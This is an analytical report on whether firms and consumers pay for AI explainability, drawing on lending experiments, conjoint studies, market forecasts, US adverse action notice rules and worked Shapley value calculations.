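# Do Buyers Pay for Explainability? Evidence from Lending, Medicine, Insurance and the EU AI Act

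## What buyers could be paying for, and how to tell

Explainability is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with telling people why a model gave a particular output, such as a refused loan, or how the model works in general. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem back to at least the mid-1970s, when researchers met it in rule-based programs called expert systems. Neural networks made it harder because they compute their outputs from millions or billions of learned numbers that nobody can simply read.

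Some industries have to give reasons for their decisions. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice, which usually lists reason codes, standard phrases such as "length of credit history". Regulators also press insurers and the makers of medical software to account for their models. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies its heaviest duties to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that score individuals' credit. Lenders have been buying explanations for decades, so there is a long record of what firms pay for when they have to explain a model.

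That record now matters to AI developers because some of them expect regulated customers to help fund interpretability, meaning research and tools that examine a neural network's internal workings as well as its inputs and outputs. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, wrote that the company hopes for a commercial advantage in industries that prize explanations. The start-up geniosAI, which had $19.1 million in funding in November 2026, similarly expects financial firms to spend money on AI whose answers they can trace, according to PYMNTS's *geniosAI Raises $19.1 Million to Bring Traceable AI Analysis to Financial Institutions* (2026). Whether these companies are right depends on why the customer buys. A bank that wants to understand its model will pay more for a better explanation, but if it wants a document on file for an examiner,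 it will buy the cheapest one the examiner accepts, and the seller will earn nothing extra for better interpretability.

### Four goods under one name

Vendors sell at least four different things as explainability. One is an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly, such as a points table that adds 40 points for ten years of credit history and subtracts 25 for a missed payment. A second is a post-hoc explanation, which software computes after the fact for a model that nobody can read. For example, a report might show that high card balances account for 60% of the drop in an applicant's score. That report is a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit or blame, often using Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order in which inputs could be added.

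Documentation describes a model as a whole but does not explain individual outputs. The usual example is the model card, a short standard document on a model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. A hospital might learn from one that the developer never tested the model on children. Validation evidence comes from model validation, in which people who did not build the model check that it is sound and fit for its use. A typical example is a table comparing the default rate a model predicted for last year's borrowers with the actual rate.

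A case from medicine shows how much these goods can differ. In the mid-1990s researchers trained a neural network to decide which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit, and the network rated patients with asthma as low-risk. As Mohammadi and colleagues retell it, hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care and most of them survived, so the network learned from the records to associate asthma with survival. Validators who tested the network on more records from the same hospitals would have found the same pattern and could well have approved the network. A model card could have reported its accuracy truthfully without revealing the error. Any doctor reading a points table would have seen that asthma lowered the risk score. A post-hoc explanation might also have revealed the error, if someone had asked for one on a patient with asthma and the software had listed enough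 of the inputs. Sellers can choose how many inputs the software lists. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that Facebook's advertising model probably draws on dozens of facts about a user, but one explanation it gave for an advertisement listed three.

The terminology does not help a buyer tell the four goods apart. Researchers often reserve "interpretability" for how far people can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" for the ability to give reasons for its outputs, but *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes that they do so inconsistently. It also notes that research on post-hoc methods mostly scores explanations by how well they approximate the model, and seldom by whether non-technical staff can understand them. A bank that contracts only for "explainability" could receive any of the four goods, or an attribution that scores very well on technical measures but that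 its loan officers cannot use.

### Who pays, and who receives

Firms buy these goods for three reasons: the law requires it, they fear liability or loss, or they want to make better decisions. A legal duty makes firms spend even if nobody finds the result useful. Fear of loss makes them spend even without a rule, as when a bank worries that a faulty model will cost it money or land it in court. *Auditing of AI* (2024) uses audits to show the contrast: investors press managers for financial audits to manage their own risk, while policymakers press technology firms for AI audits partly to keep their own political legitimacy.

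Barclays may be an example of a buyer that wants explainability for its own reasons. Two of its quantitative analysts, Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, described their method for monitoring AI to Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. The method uses mechanistic interpretability, which traces computations inside a network. Tatsat and Shater (2026) present it in *Beyond the black box* as a way to identify and locate changes in those computations. Their work shows interest inside a large bank, but because they are the bank's own analysts, it is little evidence of what Barclays would pay a vendor.

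Practitioners differ on why they want explanations. *Position* (2026) surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explainability methods about a recent project and let them name several goals. About 59% named understanding patterns in data, the same share named trust, and 53% named debugging. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned regulatory compliance. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) interviewed engineers in safety-critical industries about AI tools that help draft software requirements and designs. The engineers said that a tool that cannot explain its output complicates compliance and forces extensive manual checking. The answers probably differ because people who work on models use explanations to find faults, while people who answer to a regulator need an audit trail.

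Both samples are small (the interviewers heard little new after six conversations), and neither study measured willingness to pay, the most a person or firm would give up to obtain something. Interviewees can call explainability essential without having to pay for it. The complaint about manual checking is more informative because it gives a rough upper limit on the price: an explanation that saves an engineer two days is worth up to two days' wages to the employer, regardless of what the law requires.

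The payer is also often not the person who receives the explanation. A lender pays for reason codes that go to the refused borrower, a hospital buys software that shows explanations to clinicians, and an insurer prepares documents for a regulator. The payer has reason to care about the quality of an explanation only as far as the recipient can reward the payer for a good one or penalize it for a bad one.

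Mohammadi and colleagues argue that competition could close this gap. Their mathematical model has two firms, such as lenders, and customers who differ in how much they care about quality. Customer *j*'s benefit from firm *i* is θ<sub>j</sub>q<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>, plus a term for the explanation, where q is the product's quality, p its price and θ the customer's sensitivity to quality. An explanation that customers like makes the product worth more to them, so the firm can raise its price and take some of that gain. An unregulated market can therefore supply as much explanation, on average, as a regulated one. In some cases, requiring full explanations leaves firms and consumers worse off, and letting firms choose works as well as compelling them, because firms that offer different explanations avoid price wars and suit more varied tastes.

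The result depends on customers valuing explanations and considering them when they choose a firm, which Mohammadi and colleagues assume rather than measure. A loan applicant sees the reason codes only after choosing a lender and being refused. The researchers also set the cost of adopting explanation methods at zero because advanced tools are free and open-source. This simplifies the mathematics, but if it is true, a start-up could struggle to charge for a similar tool.

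### Vague law and visible procedures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what firms do when a law requires them to achieve something without defining it. The US Civil Rights Act made discrimination illegal but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out what the word meant and measure their own compliance, according to the summary of her 1992 article in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) describes how managers then adopted antidiscrimination policies, personnel manuals and training programs, which were often largely symbolic, and how courts came to infer fair treatment from the existence of the paperwork without examining whether it worked. The courts' role in this symbolic compliance is troubling because it lets the firms' own reading of the law shape the law.

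Edelman and her co-authors tested that step in *When organizations rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges' deference grew over the period, and was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required a ruling on attributes of the organisation that were hard to observe. A neural network's reasons fit the second condition well. Anyone can see that a bank has an explanation on file, but checking whether it gives the model's real reasons takes skill and access to the model.

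From the early 1980s, audits multiplied in the United Kingdom and North America, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. In *The Audit Society*, subtitled "Rituals of Verification", Power traces this growth to political demands.

Several papers apply these ideas to AI. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of corporate AI governance, concludes that AI policy is open to the process Edelman described. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) frames this as an incentive problem, because if outsiders can observe only documents and standard test results, a vendor can supply those without reducing any harm. The documents may still be worth having, since *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) holds that legal form alone, including model cards and change logs, typically makes the public somewhat more accepting of AI. So a firm can find it worthwhile to pay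 for a compliance artifact, meaning a document or output that satisfies a rule without changing anyone's understanding or decisions.

A serious reply to all this is that procedures need people to run them, and those people can become good at the underlying job. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers at US firms, who worked under a law that critics called weak, incomplete and confusing. They found that attention had moved beyond notices and consent forms towards preventing violations of what consumers expect. Their later comparison of countries, *Privacy on the Ground*, is even harder to reconcile with Edelman. It reports the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where regulation was more ambiguous, while firms in more rule-bound France and Spain tended towards compliance processes.

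The US interviews were with officers whose peers had named them as industry leaders, so ordinary firms may look more like Edelman's. But Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the change to forces including an active regulator in the Federal Trade Commission, privacy advocates, pressure from the market and the press, and a new profession. Vague law seems to have produced competence where outsiders could embarrass or punish a firm for bad results, and they may or may not be able to do that for bad explanations of models.

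The research to date cannot settle the matter for AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies and found that practitioners' awareness had grown and that the work had become more professional and routine, which favors the reply. It also found that practitioners often lack the training and organisational support to do the work well. Of the studies, 106 relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of this literature records what practitioners say about their work.

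### Market forecasts are poor evidence of demand

Research vendors sell reports that put a dollar value on the "explainable AI" market. Market Glass, BCC Research's *Global Explainable AI Market* and 360iResearch's *Explainable AI Market* all give a figure for 2024. Other reports cover broader markets. ABI Research's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Market Analysis* (2024) covers all AI software, and *Responsible AI Market Analysis & Forecast*, sold through Amazon's cloud marketplace, covers explainability along with fairness and transparency.

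| Source | Market | 2024, $ billion | 2030, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Glass | Explainable AI | 226.1 | 657.2 |
| *Explainable AI Market* | Explainable AI | 8.42 | 25.52 |
| BCC Research | Explainable AI | 7.8 | 22.6 |
| *Responsible AI Market Analysis & Forecast* | Responsible AI | 1.09 | 10.26 |
| ABI Research | All AI software | 98 | 391.43 |

Market Glass's figure is 29 times BCC Research's for the same year and more than double ABI Research's figure for all AI software. Market Glass may have used the wrong units, though its numbers for the United States and China are on the same scale. Even excluding that figure, the explainable AI market is estimated at seven or eight times the size of the responsible AI market, which supposedly includes it.

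The other forecasts for 2030 are closer together. Grand View Research's *Explainable AI Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report*, Knowledge Sourcing's *Explainable AI Market*, NextMSC's *Explainable AI (XAI) Market* (2025) and Lucintel's *Explainable AI Market Report* (2026) all fall between $21 billion and $25 billion. But Knowledge Sourcing projects annual growth of 15% and NextMSC projects 21%, so the similar totals are weak evidence that the range is right.

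A larger problem is that the vendors count products bought for more than their explanations. Grand View Research's applications include fraud detection, drug discovery and predictive maintenance. 360iResearch's list of companies includes specialists such as Fiddler Labs, but also Alphabet, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Salesforce, which mostly sell other things. A bank that buys a fraud detector with an explanation screen wants to catch fraud, but the total doesn't show how much it would have paid for the screen or whether a regulator made it ask for one. IT-Online still ran Grand View Research's text as news, and Mohammadi and colleagues cited an earlier NextMSC forecast of $21.0 billion by 2030 to support their remark that explainable AI was gaining traction.

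### Four tests of a purchase

Better evidence comes from asking four questions about particular purchases. The first is whether the explanation is faithful. A faithful explanation matches what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible. A tester can check this by changing the input that the explanation cites and running the model again. If high card balances were the reason for a rejection, lowering them should raise the score. A points table is automatically faithful, and for a model card the equivalent question is whether its statements are true. Buyers care about faithfulness but have trouble judging it. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners who work with language software named faithfulness and simplicity as their main requirements. Evaluating the quality of explanations was among their chief difficulties, and 73% reported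 low satisfaction with the methods they used.

A perfectly faithful explanation can still go unread. To check whether people read explanations, hospitals can count how often clinicians open them, and researchers can ask refused borrowers what their notices said.

The best evidence on whether an explanation changes decisions comes from comparing people who receive it with people who see only the model's output, ideally after assigning them at random. Validation evidence has changed a decision if a bank repaired or rejected a model because of what its validators found. A changed decision can also be a worse one, since a plausible but unfaithful explanation may persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

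If buyers want explanations for more than compliance, they should keep paying for them when the law no longer requires them. Legislatures seldom repeal such rules, so researchers usually rely on indirect evidence, such as firms that buy more than the rule requires or explain models it doesn't cover. Those firms may still be spending because they fear lawsuits, so it also matters whether the explanations changed what they did. Experiments can remove both the rule and the threat of a lawsuit by offering people an explanation at a price and letting them decline.

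## What people pay for an explanation when no rule requires one

### What an explanation is worth

Whether someone offers too much or too little for an explanation depends on what it is worth to them. Decision theory gives a benchmark. The value of an explanation is the expected payoff of the best decision a person can make with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it:

V = Σ<sub>e</sub> P(e) · max<sub>a</sub> E[payoff of a | e] − max<sub>a</sub> E[payoff of a]

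Here *e* ranges over the explanations the person might receive, and *a* over the actions they could take. An explanation that could never change the decision has a value of 0 by this measure, even if it is interesting.

Suppose a loan earns the lender 10 if the borrower repays and loses 40 if the borrower defaults. A model flags an applicant as high-risk, and flagged applicants default with probability 0.30. Approving the loan would earn 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 40 = −5 on average, so the loan officer refuses and earns 0. Half the time the flag comes from a gap in the applicant's employment, and half the time from something else, such as missed payments. An explanation would tell the officer which it was, but if the default probability is 0.30 in both cases, the officer refuses either way and the explanation is worth 0.

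Now suppose the officer knows that the applicant spent the gap studying, which the model does not take into account. If the gap caused the flag, the true risk is only 0.10, and approving the loan earns 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 40 = 5. If something else caused it, the risk is still 0.30 and the officer should refuse. With the explanation, the officer approves in half of cases and earns 2.5 on average. Without it, the average risk is 0.20 and approving earns 0, the same as refusing, so the officer's knowledge is worth nothing on its own. The explanation is therefore worth 2.5.

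The value also depends on how undecided the officer is. If the gap caused 80% of flags, an officer who knew about the studying could approve without an explanation and earn 3, so the explanation would add only 1. If it caused 10% of flags, the explanation would be worth 0.5. Two lenders could therefore get very different value from the same software, with equally faithful explanations, depending on what information their staff have that the model lacks.

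Explanations can make decisions worse, because people don't always manage to ignore an unhelpful one. This formula assumes they can, so it never gives an explanation a value below 0. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 257 medical students made diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. On those figures, explanations help on average only if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time.

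### Loan officers who would rather not know

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people want explanations when they are free to decline them. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real $10,000 loans. They compared two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by an AI and the other high-risk. Chan's registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Half would have a personal stake in whether the borrowers repaid. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, participants with a stake received a $1.00 bonus if the loan was repaid, while the others received a fixed $0.50 bonus.

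In Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. That gap alone could reflect impatience, since reading an explanation takes time and Prolific participants have other studies to do. The comparison between the two bonus groups is stronger evidence because Chan assigned people to them at random. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the other group to ask for the score, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference in avoidance was about 10 points in one condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness. It almost vanished when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details.

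Participants seem to have been protecting themselves from learning that the AI had counted race and gender against a borrower. Those who did learn this were 7.4 percentage points more likely to move toward treating the two borrowers equally, a rise of about two-fifths. That choice costs money for someone whose bonus depends on repayment. A participant who hasn't seen the explanation can follow the score and think of it as a matter of risk. The explanation therefore has a downside that the formula leaves out, unless "payoff" includes how people feel about themselves.

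Ignorance was less useful as a defense against other people. Chan let participants cut the bonuses of others who had followed the AI's biased recommendation, and Altiorem reports that they took away 13.3% of those people's earnings on average. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. Under the plan, participants would pay only one cent for each dollar they removed, so the penalties don't show strong anger. But they suggest that avoiding an explanation is risky if someone can later prove it was available.

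Chan's other experiment was designed to measure willingness to pay for an explanation when fairness was not at issue. Participants had to predict whether a past applicant, whom an AI had labeled high-risk, had repaid a loan, and they could pay to learn the main feature behind the label. The plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), called for 1,000 participants and used a standard method of finding out what people would pay. Each participant names a maximum price, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the maximum, the participant buys at the drawn price. Participants do best to name their true maximum, because a false one can only lead to a bad purchase or a missed good one. Chan also planned to show half the participants the explanation only after their prediction was final, when it could satisfy their curiosity but not help them earn the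 bonus.

The applicant had a two-year gap in employment. Participants named a price for the explanation, received a free note saying that the applicant had spent those two years in an accredited training program, and then named a price again. As in the worked example, the note made the explanation more valuable, because a label based on the gap was now probably wrong. But the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that willingness to pay fell by 25.6%, and that it rose only among participants who had taken a short tutorial on how the note related to the explanation, by 23.7%.

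The people with the most use for an explanation offered less for it until a tutorial showed them how to use it. They may have felt that the note had already answered their question. They knew why the applicant had been out of work, but may not have realized that this mattered only if the AI had relied on the employment gap. Fading curiosity could also explain the lower offers, since the note always came second, though people who took the tutorial saw it second too and offered more. The tutorial may also have hinted at the answer Chan wanted, which would make the 23.7% rise somewhat too large.

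### Consumers like explanations but pay little for them

Consumers have less reason to avoid explanations, and several studies have tried to measure how much they value them. The usual method is choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in price and several other features. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature matters and how much more people would pay for it.

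For *Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert ran such a study of personal AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. Participants valued explainability, but small costs were enough to offset its appeal. They hardly cared about the assistants' energy use. People also tend to be more generous with imaginary money than with their own, so real buyers may pay even less for explainability. In their working paper, König and colleagues (2021) concluded that consumer demand would hardly bring about explainable AI and that regulation would have to.

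A later study in Japan looks more encouraging for sellers. Researchers at Osaka University gave 833 adults a choice of AI assistants that varied in transparency, user satisfaction, monthly cost and energy use. According to Asia Research News' *AI assistants offer challenging choice*, transparency had the largest effect on their choices and mattered most to people who believed they controlled their own lives. Cost still put people off, and the lead researcher, Tomohiro Ioku, called transparency and environmental impact "still secondary concerns for many consumers".

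The two findings are easier to reconcile than they seem, because the importance of a feature in a conjoint study depends on how widely the researchers vary it. If the monthly fee ranges from $5 to $6 while transparency ranges from none to complete, transparency will seem to matter more than price. A ranking of features is therefore weak evidence of what anyone would pay. The German finding is more useful to a seller because it measures explainability directly against cost.

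Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, used small amounts of real money in an experiment with 449 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. The participants ran a virtual lemonade stand for 14 days. Each day they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser recommended a number. Everyone got the same quality of advice, but its wording varied. One group read only that the algorithm recommended, say, six cups. Others read that the recommendation drew on several years of data from lemonade stands, with or without a mention of the player's own sales or of "90 percent certainty". A fifth group believed the adviser was a human expert.

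On the last day, the advice was no longer free, and players said how much they would pay to keep it. Those whose algorithm came without an explanation offered 1.005 coins on average, and those given one of the three explanations offered 1.774, or 76.5% more. A coin was worth two cents, so an explanation added about a cent and a half to the average offer. Having an explanation did not clearly affect whether players bought the advice.

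It is less clear what they were paying for. The researchers had set the advice to match each day's actual demand, apart from one deliberate failure, so the sentence about years of lemonade data did not describe how the advice was produced. The sentence was also the same every day, so it could not help a player spot bad advice. A player who made the best use of the weather forecast would have gained only about 0.8 coins a day from perfect advice, yet people with an explanation offered roughly twice that. They also chose their own price, so they had no particular reason to state their true maximum.

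The labels did affect how players reacted to the failure. On the seventh day the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. Use of the advice then fell by 41% among players without an explanation, but by only 16% among those who had read that it considered their own sales and 21% among those who had read about its certainty. Players gained by continuing to use the adviser because the researchers made it accurate again. If they had left it broken, the explanations would have cost the players money. A seller who wants to keep people using a product can apparently get a good part of the benefit of a faithful explanation from one reassuring sentence, which is much cheaper to provide.

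### When full explanation can harm consumers

If people avoid explanations or undervalue them, a voluntary market may supply too few. The model of Mohammadi and colleagues, in which an unregulated market can do as well as a regulated one, points nearly the other way, largely because of how it treats explanations. The explanation term in a customer's benefit is

−t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

ξ is the share of a decision that the firm explains, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. If a lender's model uses eight facts about an applicant, explaining six of them gives a higher ξ than explaining two. The customer prefers explanation style *x*, the firm offers style *e*, and *t* measures how much a poor match bothers customers. When ξ = 1, the mismatch term disappears because a full explanation satisfies everyone. Firms first decide whether to explain, then choose their quality *q* at a cost of βq², and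 then set their prices.

The harm arises when two firms explain in different styles and customers care a lot about explanations. Each firm can then charge more to the customers who prefer its style. The more fully both firms explain, the less their styles differ. If they offer the same quality, each can charge t(1 − ξ), where ξ is the share of each decision they explain. With *t* at 1, the price is 0.5 when firms explain half of each decision, 0.1 when they explain nine-tenths, and close to zero when they explain nearly everything. Because quality still costs money, a rule that requires full explanations can push both firms into losses and out of the market, leaving customers with nothing to buy. Without regulation, both firms choose ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt), so they leave part of each decision unexplained even though explaining is free.

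So the harm comes from requiring firms to explain everything. In the same model, a mandate set at the right level leaves society as a whole at least as well off as a rule that lets firms opt out. A later version of the study, accepted by the journal *Marketing Science*, focuses on insurance. It is more critical of mandates and favors optional explanations. Davis's *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers* reports the later version's finding that customers may prefer less than full explanation because firms would then offer better products.

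Whether the harm is realistic depends mostly on the model's assumption that firms differ only in quality, price and explanations. Real insurers also differ in their brands, agents and coverage, and they still would if they explained every premium in full. It is hard to believe that one would leave the market because its explanations had become too similar to a competitor's. The model also assumes that explaining doesn't make the AI less accurate and that nobody uses explanations to game or copy it.

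Some evidence suggests that people differ in the style of explanation they want. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), people preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the decision, but only when the lender had approved the loan. For refusals, the study's three formats did about equally well. People who scored higher on a test of deliberate thinking preferred lower-level features in loan explanations.

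In the model, when *t* is small, so that customers choose mainly on quality, each firm's price and profit are the same whether both firms explain or neither does. The German conjoint study suggests that *t* is small, at least for AI assistants. A firm in such a market could not recover the cost of a better explanation by charging more. Even where customers care a lot, only the higher-quality firm can gain by explaining when its competitor doesn't.

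### From online participants to corporate buyers

None of these experiments involved a purchasing department, and their dollar amounts are almost no help in estimating what a firm would pay. A firm buys explanations for thousands of decisions at once. If each unit in the worked example is $100, the explanation is worth $250 whenever the officer knows something relevant. A lender with 10,000 flagged applicants a year, whose officers had such knowledge about one in twenty, would gain $125,000 a year, which is the most it should pay annually if it only wants better decisions.

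The direction of the effects may carry over better than their size. A firm should be able to correct the mistake Chan's participants made with the private note, because it can try the software on old cases and count how many decisions improve. A short tutorial was enough to correct it for people on Prolific. But the manager who signs the contract may never handle applications and may not know what the loan officers know, in which case nobody involved in the purchase can see the value.

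Firms are likely to avoid explanations more than the experimental participants did. A lender makes its money from repayment, like the participants who avoided explanations most, and discovering that its model penalizes women could bring a lawsuit as well as a bad conscience. US lenders must give refused applicants reasons, but they can choose how much further to examine the model. Penalties like those in Chan's experiment would discourage avoidance if the firm expects a court or a journalist to ask why it never checked.

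Recent research on professionals covers users of explanations more than buyers. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a study by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals. Those who got explanations with the AI's recommendations made worse decisions than those who got only the recommendations. Experience evidently didn't protect them from a persuasive explanation, so we have no good reason to assume that professional buyers would see through a reassuring label like the ones in the lemonade game.

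Researchers have run pricing studies on real corporate buyers for other products. University of Mannheim's *Sustainability comes at a price* describes one with 447 buyers from industries including cars, chemicals and machinery, who could become suspicious when a sustainable product was unexpectedly cheap. If buyers feel the same about explanations, a vendor might do better with a high price than a low one, even when competing with free software. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of explainability. Researchers could run one fairly simply by offering buyers the same model with and without explanations, at different prices, for a use that no regulator covers, such as forecasting a warehouse's stock.

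## How lenders turn a credit denial into stated reasons

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when a loan officer or a points table usually made the decision. The duty has changed little since then, although some lenders now use models that nobody can interpret directly. These lenders must still turn the model's output into a few short phrases in a letter, and the law leaves much of the method to them.

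### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal for lenders to discriminate on the basis of sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added other grounds, including race, religion and age, and gave refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets out the details of that right. The Federal Reserve wrote the regulation, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) republished it as *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) after Congress gave it responsibility for the rules.

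According to its report, the Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments expected lenders to be less inclined to discriminate if they knew they would have to explain a refusal. It also expected the reasons to show applicants where their credit was weak and let them correct a lender's mistakes. The CFPB gave much the same two purposes decades later, as American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence* reports.

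A stated reason can deter discrimination only if it is the real one, but it doesn't have to help the applicant unless it is also meant to teach them something, in which case it has to be clear enough to use. The regulation is much stricter about the reason being real than about its being helpful. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a denial, and these must accurately describe factors they actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice has to include it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

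But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary requires no specific number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it can either include the reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them.

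The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If a lender refuses an application because of its score, the reasons must be factors in the score. If the application passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must be factors the employee reviewed. If the score is borderline and an employee refuses the application after reviewing it further, the lender must give reasons from both stages. A lender therefore can't avoid explaining a model by having an employee decide borderline cases.

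The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a lender refuses credit partly because of a credit report or certain other outside information, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must give the score, its date, the company that supplied it and the range of possible scores. It must also list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of inquiries (recent checks on the person's credit report). Severson & Werson's *FRB's Final Adverse Action Rules* (2011) traces these score disclosures to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis.

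Key factors explain the credit score, while the reasons required under Regulation B explain the lender's decision. Suppose an applicant has a fairly good score, slightly lowered by high card balances, and the lender refuses the loan because the applicant's income is too low for it. Card balances are a key factor, but income is the reason. Under the commentary, a lender cannot substitute one for the other. A company that sells credit scores can supply the key factors with the score, but a lender that uses its own model has to work out the reasons itself.

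### Subtracting points

Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but its commentary describes two acceptable methods for a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, taken either among applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval or among all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average.

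The two averages can give different answers. Suppose a lender requires 300 points and an applicant scores 280. Credit utilization is the share of available card credit a person is using.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Near-cutoff average | Shortfall | All-applicant average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilization | 45 | 50 | 5 | 80 | 35 |
| Payment history | 170 | 190 | 20 | 185 | 15 |
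| Length of credit history | 30 | 33 | 3 | 45 | 15 |
| Inquiries | 35 | 30 | −5 | 32 | −3 |
| Total | 280 | 303 | 23 | 342 | 62 |

In this example, applicants who barely pass tend to use a lot of their card credit but pay on time. The denied applicant's main problem compared with them is payment history. Compared with everyone who applied, it is credit utilization, followed by a tie between payment history and length of history. Inquiries are not a reason under either method because the applicant did better than average on them.

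Both answers are faithful. The applicant needed 20 more points. Matching the near-cutoff group's payment history would have added 20, and matching the average applicant's utilization would have added 35. Under each method, the top reason is the only shortfall that would have been enough to get the loan approved if closed. But the remedies differ. A borrower can pay down a card in a few months, while a missed payment stays on a credit report for years.

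In this small table, the choice of average affects only the order of the reasons, since a notice with room for four would list the same three factors either way. Many real tables have a dozen or more factors, so the choice can determine which ones the notice lists. The lender also decides how far above the cutoff counts as "slightly above", and it may keep using the averages it calculated when it built the table.

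The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. This standard is loose because the two comparisons can produce different results. For instance, a lender could measure each factor against the maximum points available for it, but this method would qualify only if its results were substantially similar to those of one of the two comparisons.

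A lender with a points table can produce these reasons at little cost, since it needs only some averages and a program to do the subtraction. It therefore has almost no need to buy explanation software to meet its duty to give reasons.

### Shapley values for models without points

A neural network, or a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, has no fixed points to subtract. Late payments might add little to the predicted risk of someone with low card balances and a great deal to that of someone who is close to their limits. Shapley values deal with this by considering the inputs in every possible order. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. For a credit model, the "players" are the inputs, and the Shapley value of input *i* is

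φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *S* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. To find v(S), the software gives the inputs in *S* the applicant's real values, fills in the others from a baseline and runs the model. The second bracket is the change in the output when input *i* also takes its real value.

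Take a model with two inputs, utilization and late payments. It predicts a 10% risk of default for a baseline applicant. With the real applicant's utilization and baseline late payments, it predicts 16%. With the real late payments and baseline utilization, it predicts 14%, and with both real values it predicts 30%. There are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

Utilization: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 11

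Late payments: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 16) = 9

The values add up to 20 percentage points, the whole difference between this applicant and the baseline. Utilization alone added 6 points and late payments alone added 4. The other 10 came only because the applicant had both, and the method splits them equally between the two factors.

Equal division is a convention, and it can hide things an applicant would want to know. If the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%, this applicant would have been approved with baseline utilization alone, which lowers the risk to 14%, but not with a baseline record of late payments alone, which lowers it only to 16%. Shapley values of 11 and 9 don't show this difference.

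The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs has 1,048,576 possible sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets or uses a shortcut designed for decision trees. This can add some error.

For a points table, Shapley values reproduce the subtraction. Utilization earns the same points whatever the other factors are, so the order in which factors are added doesn't matter. If the software fills in each missing input independently, using the records of all applicants, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the all-applicant average. In the example, utilization's value is −35, the earlier shortfall with the sign reversed. If the software uses only applicants near the cutoff, the values match the near-cutoff shortfalls, again with the sign reversed.

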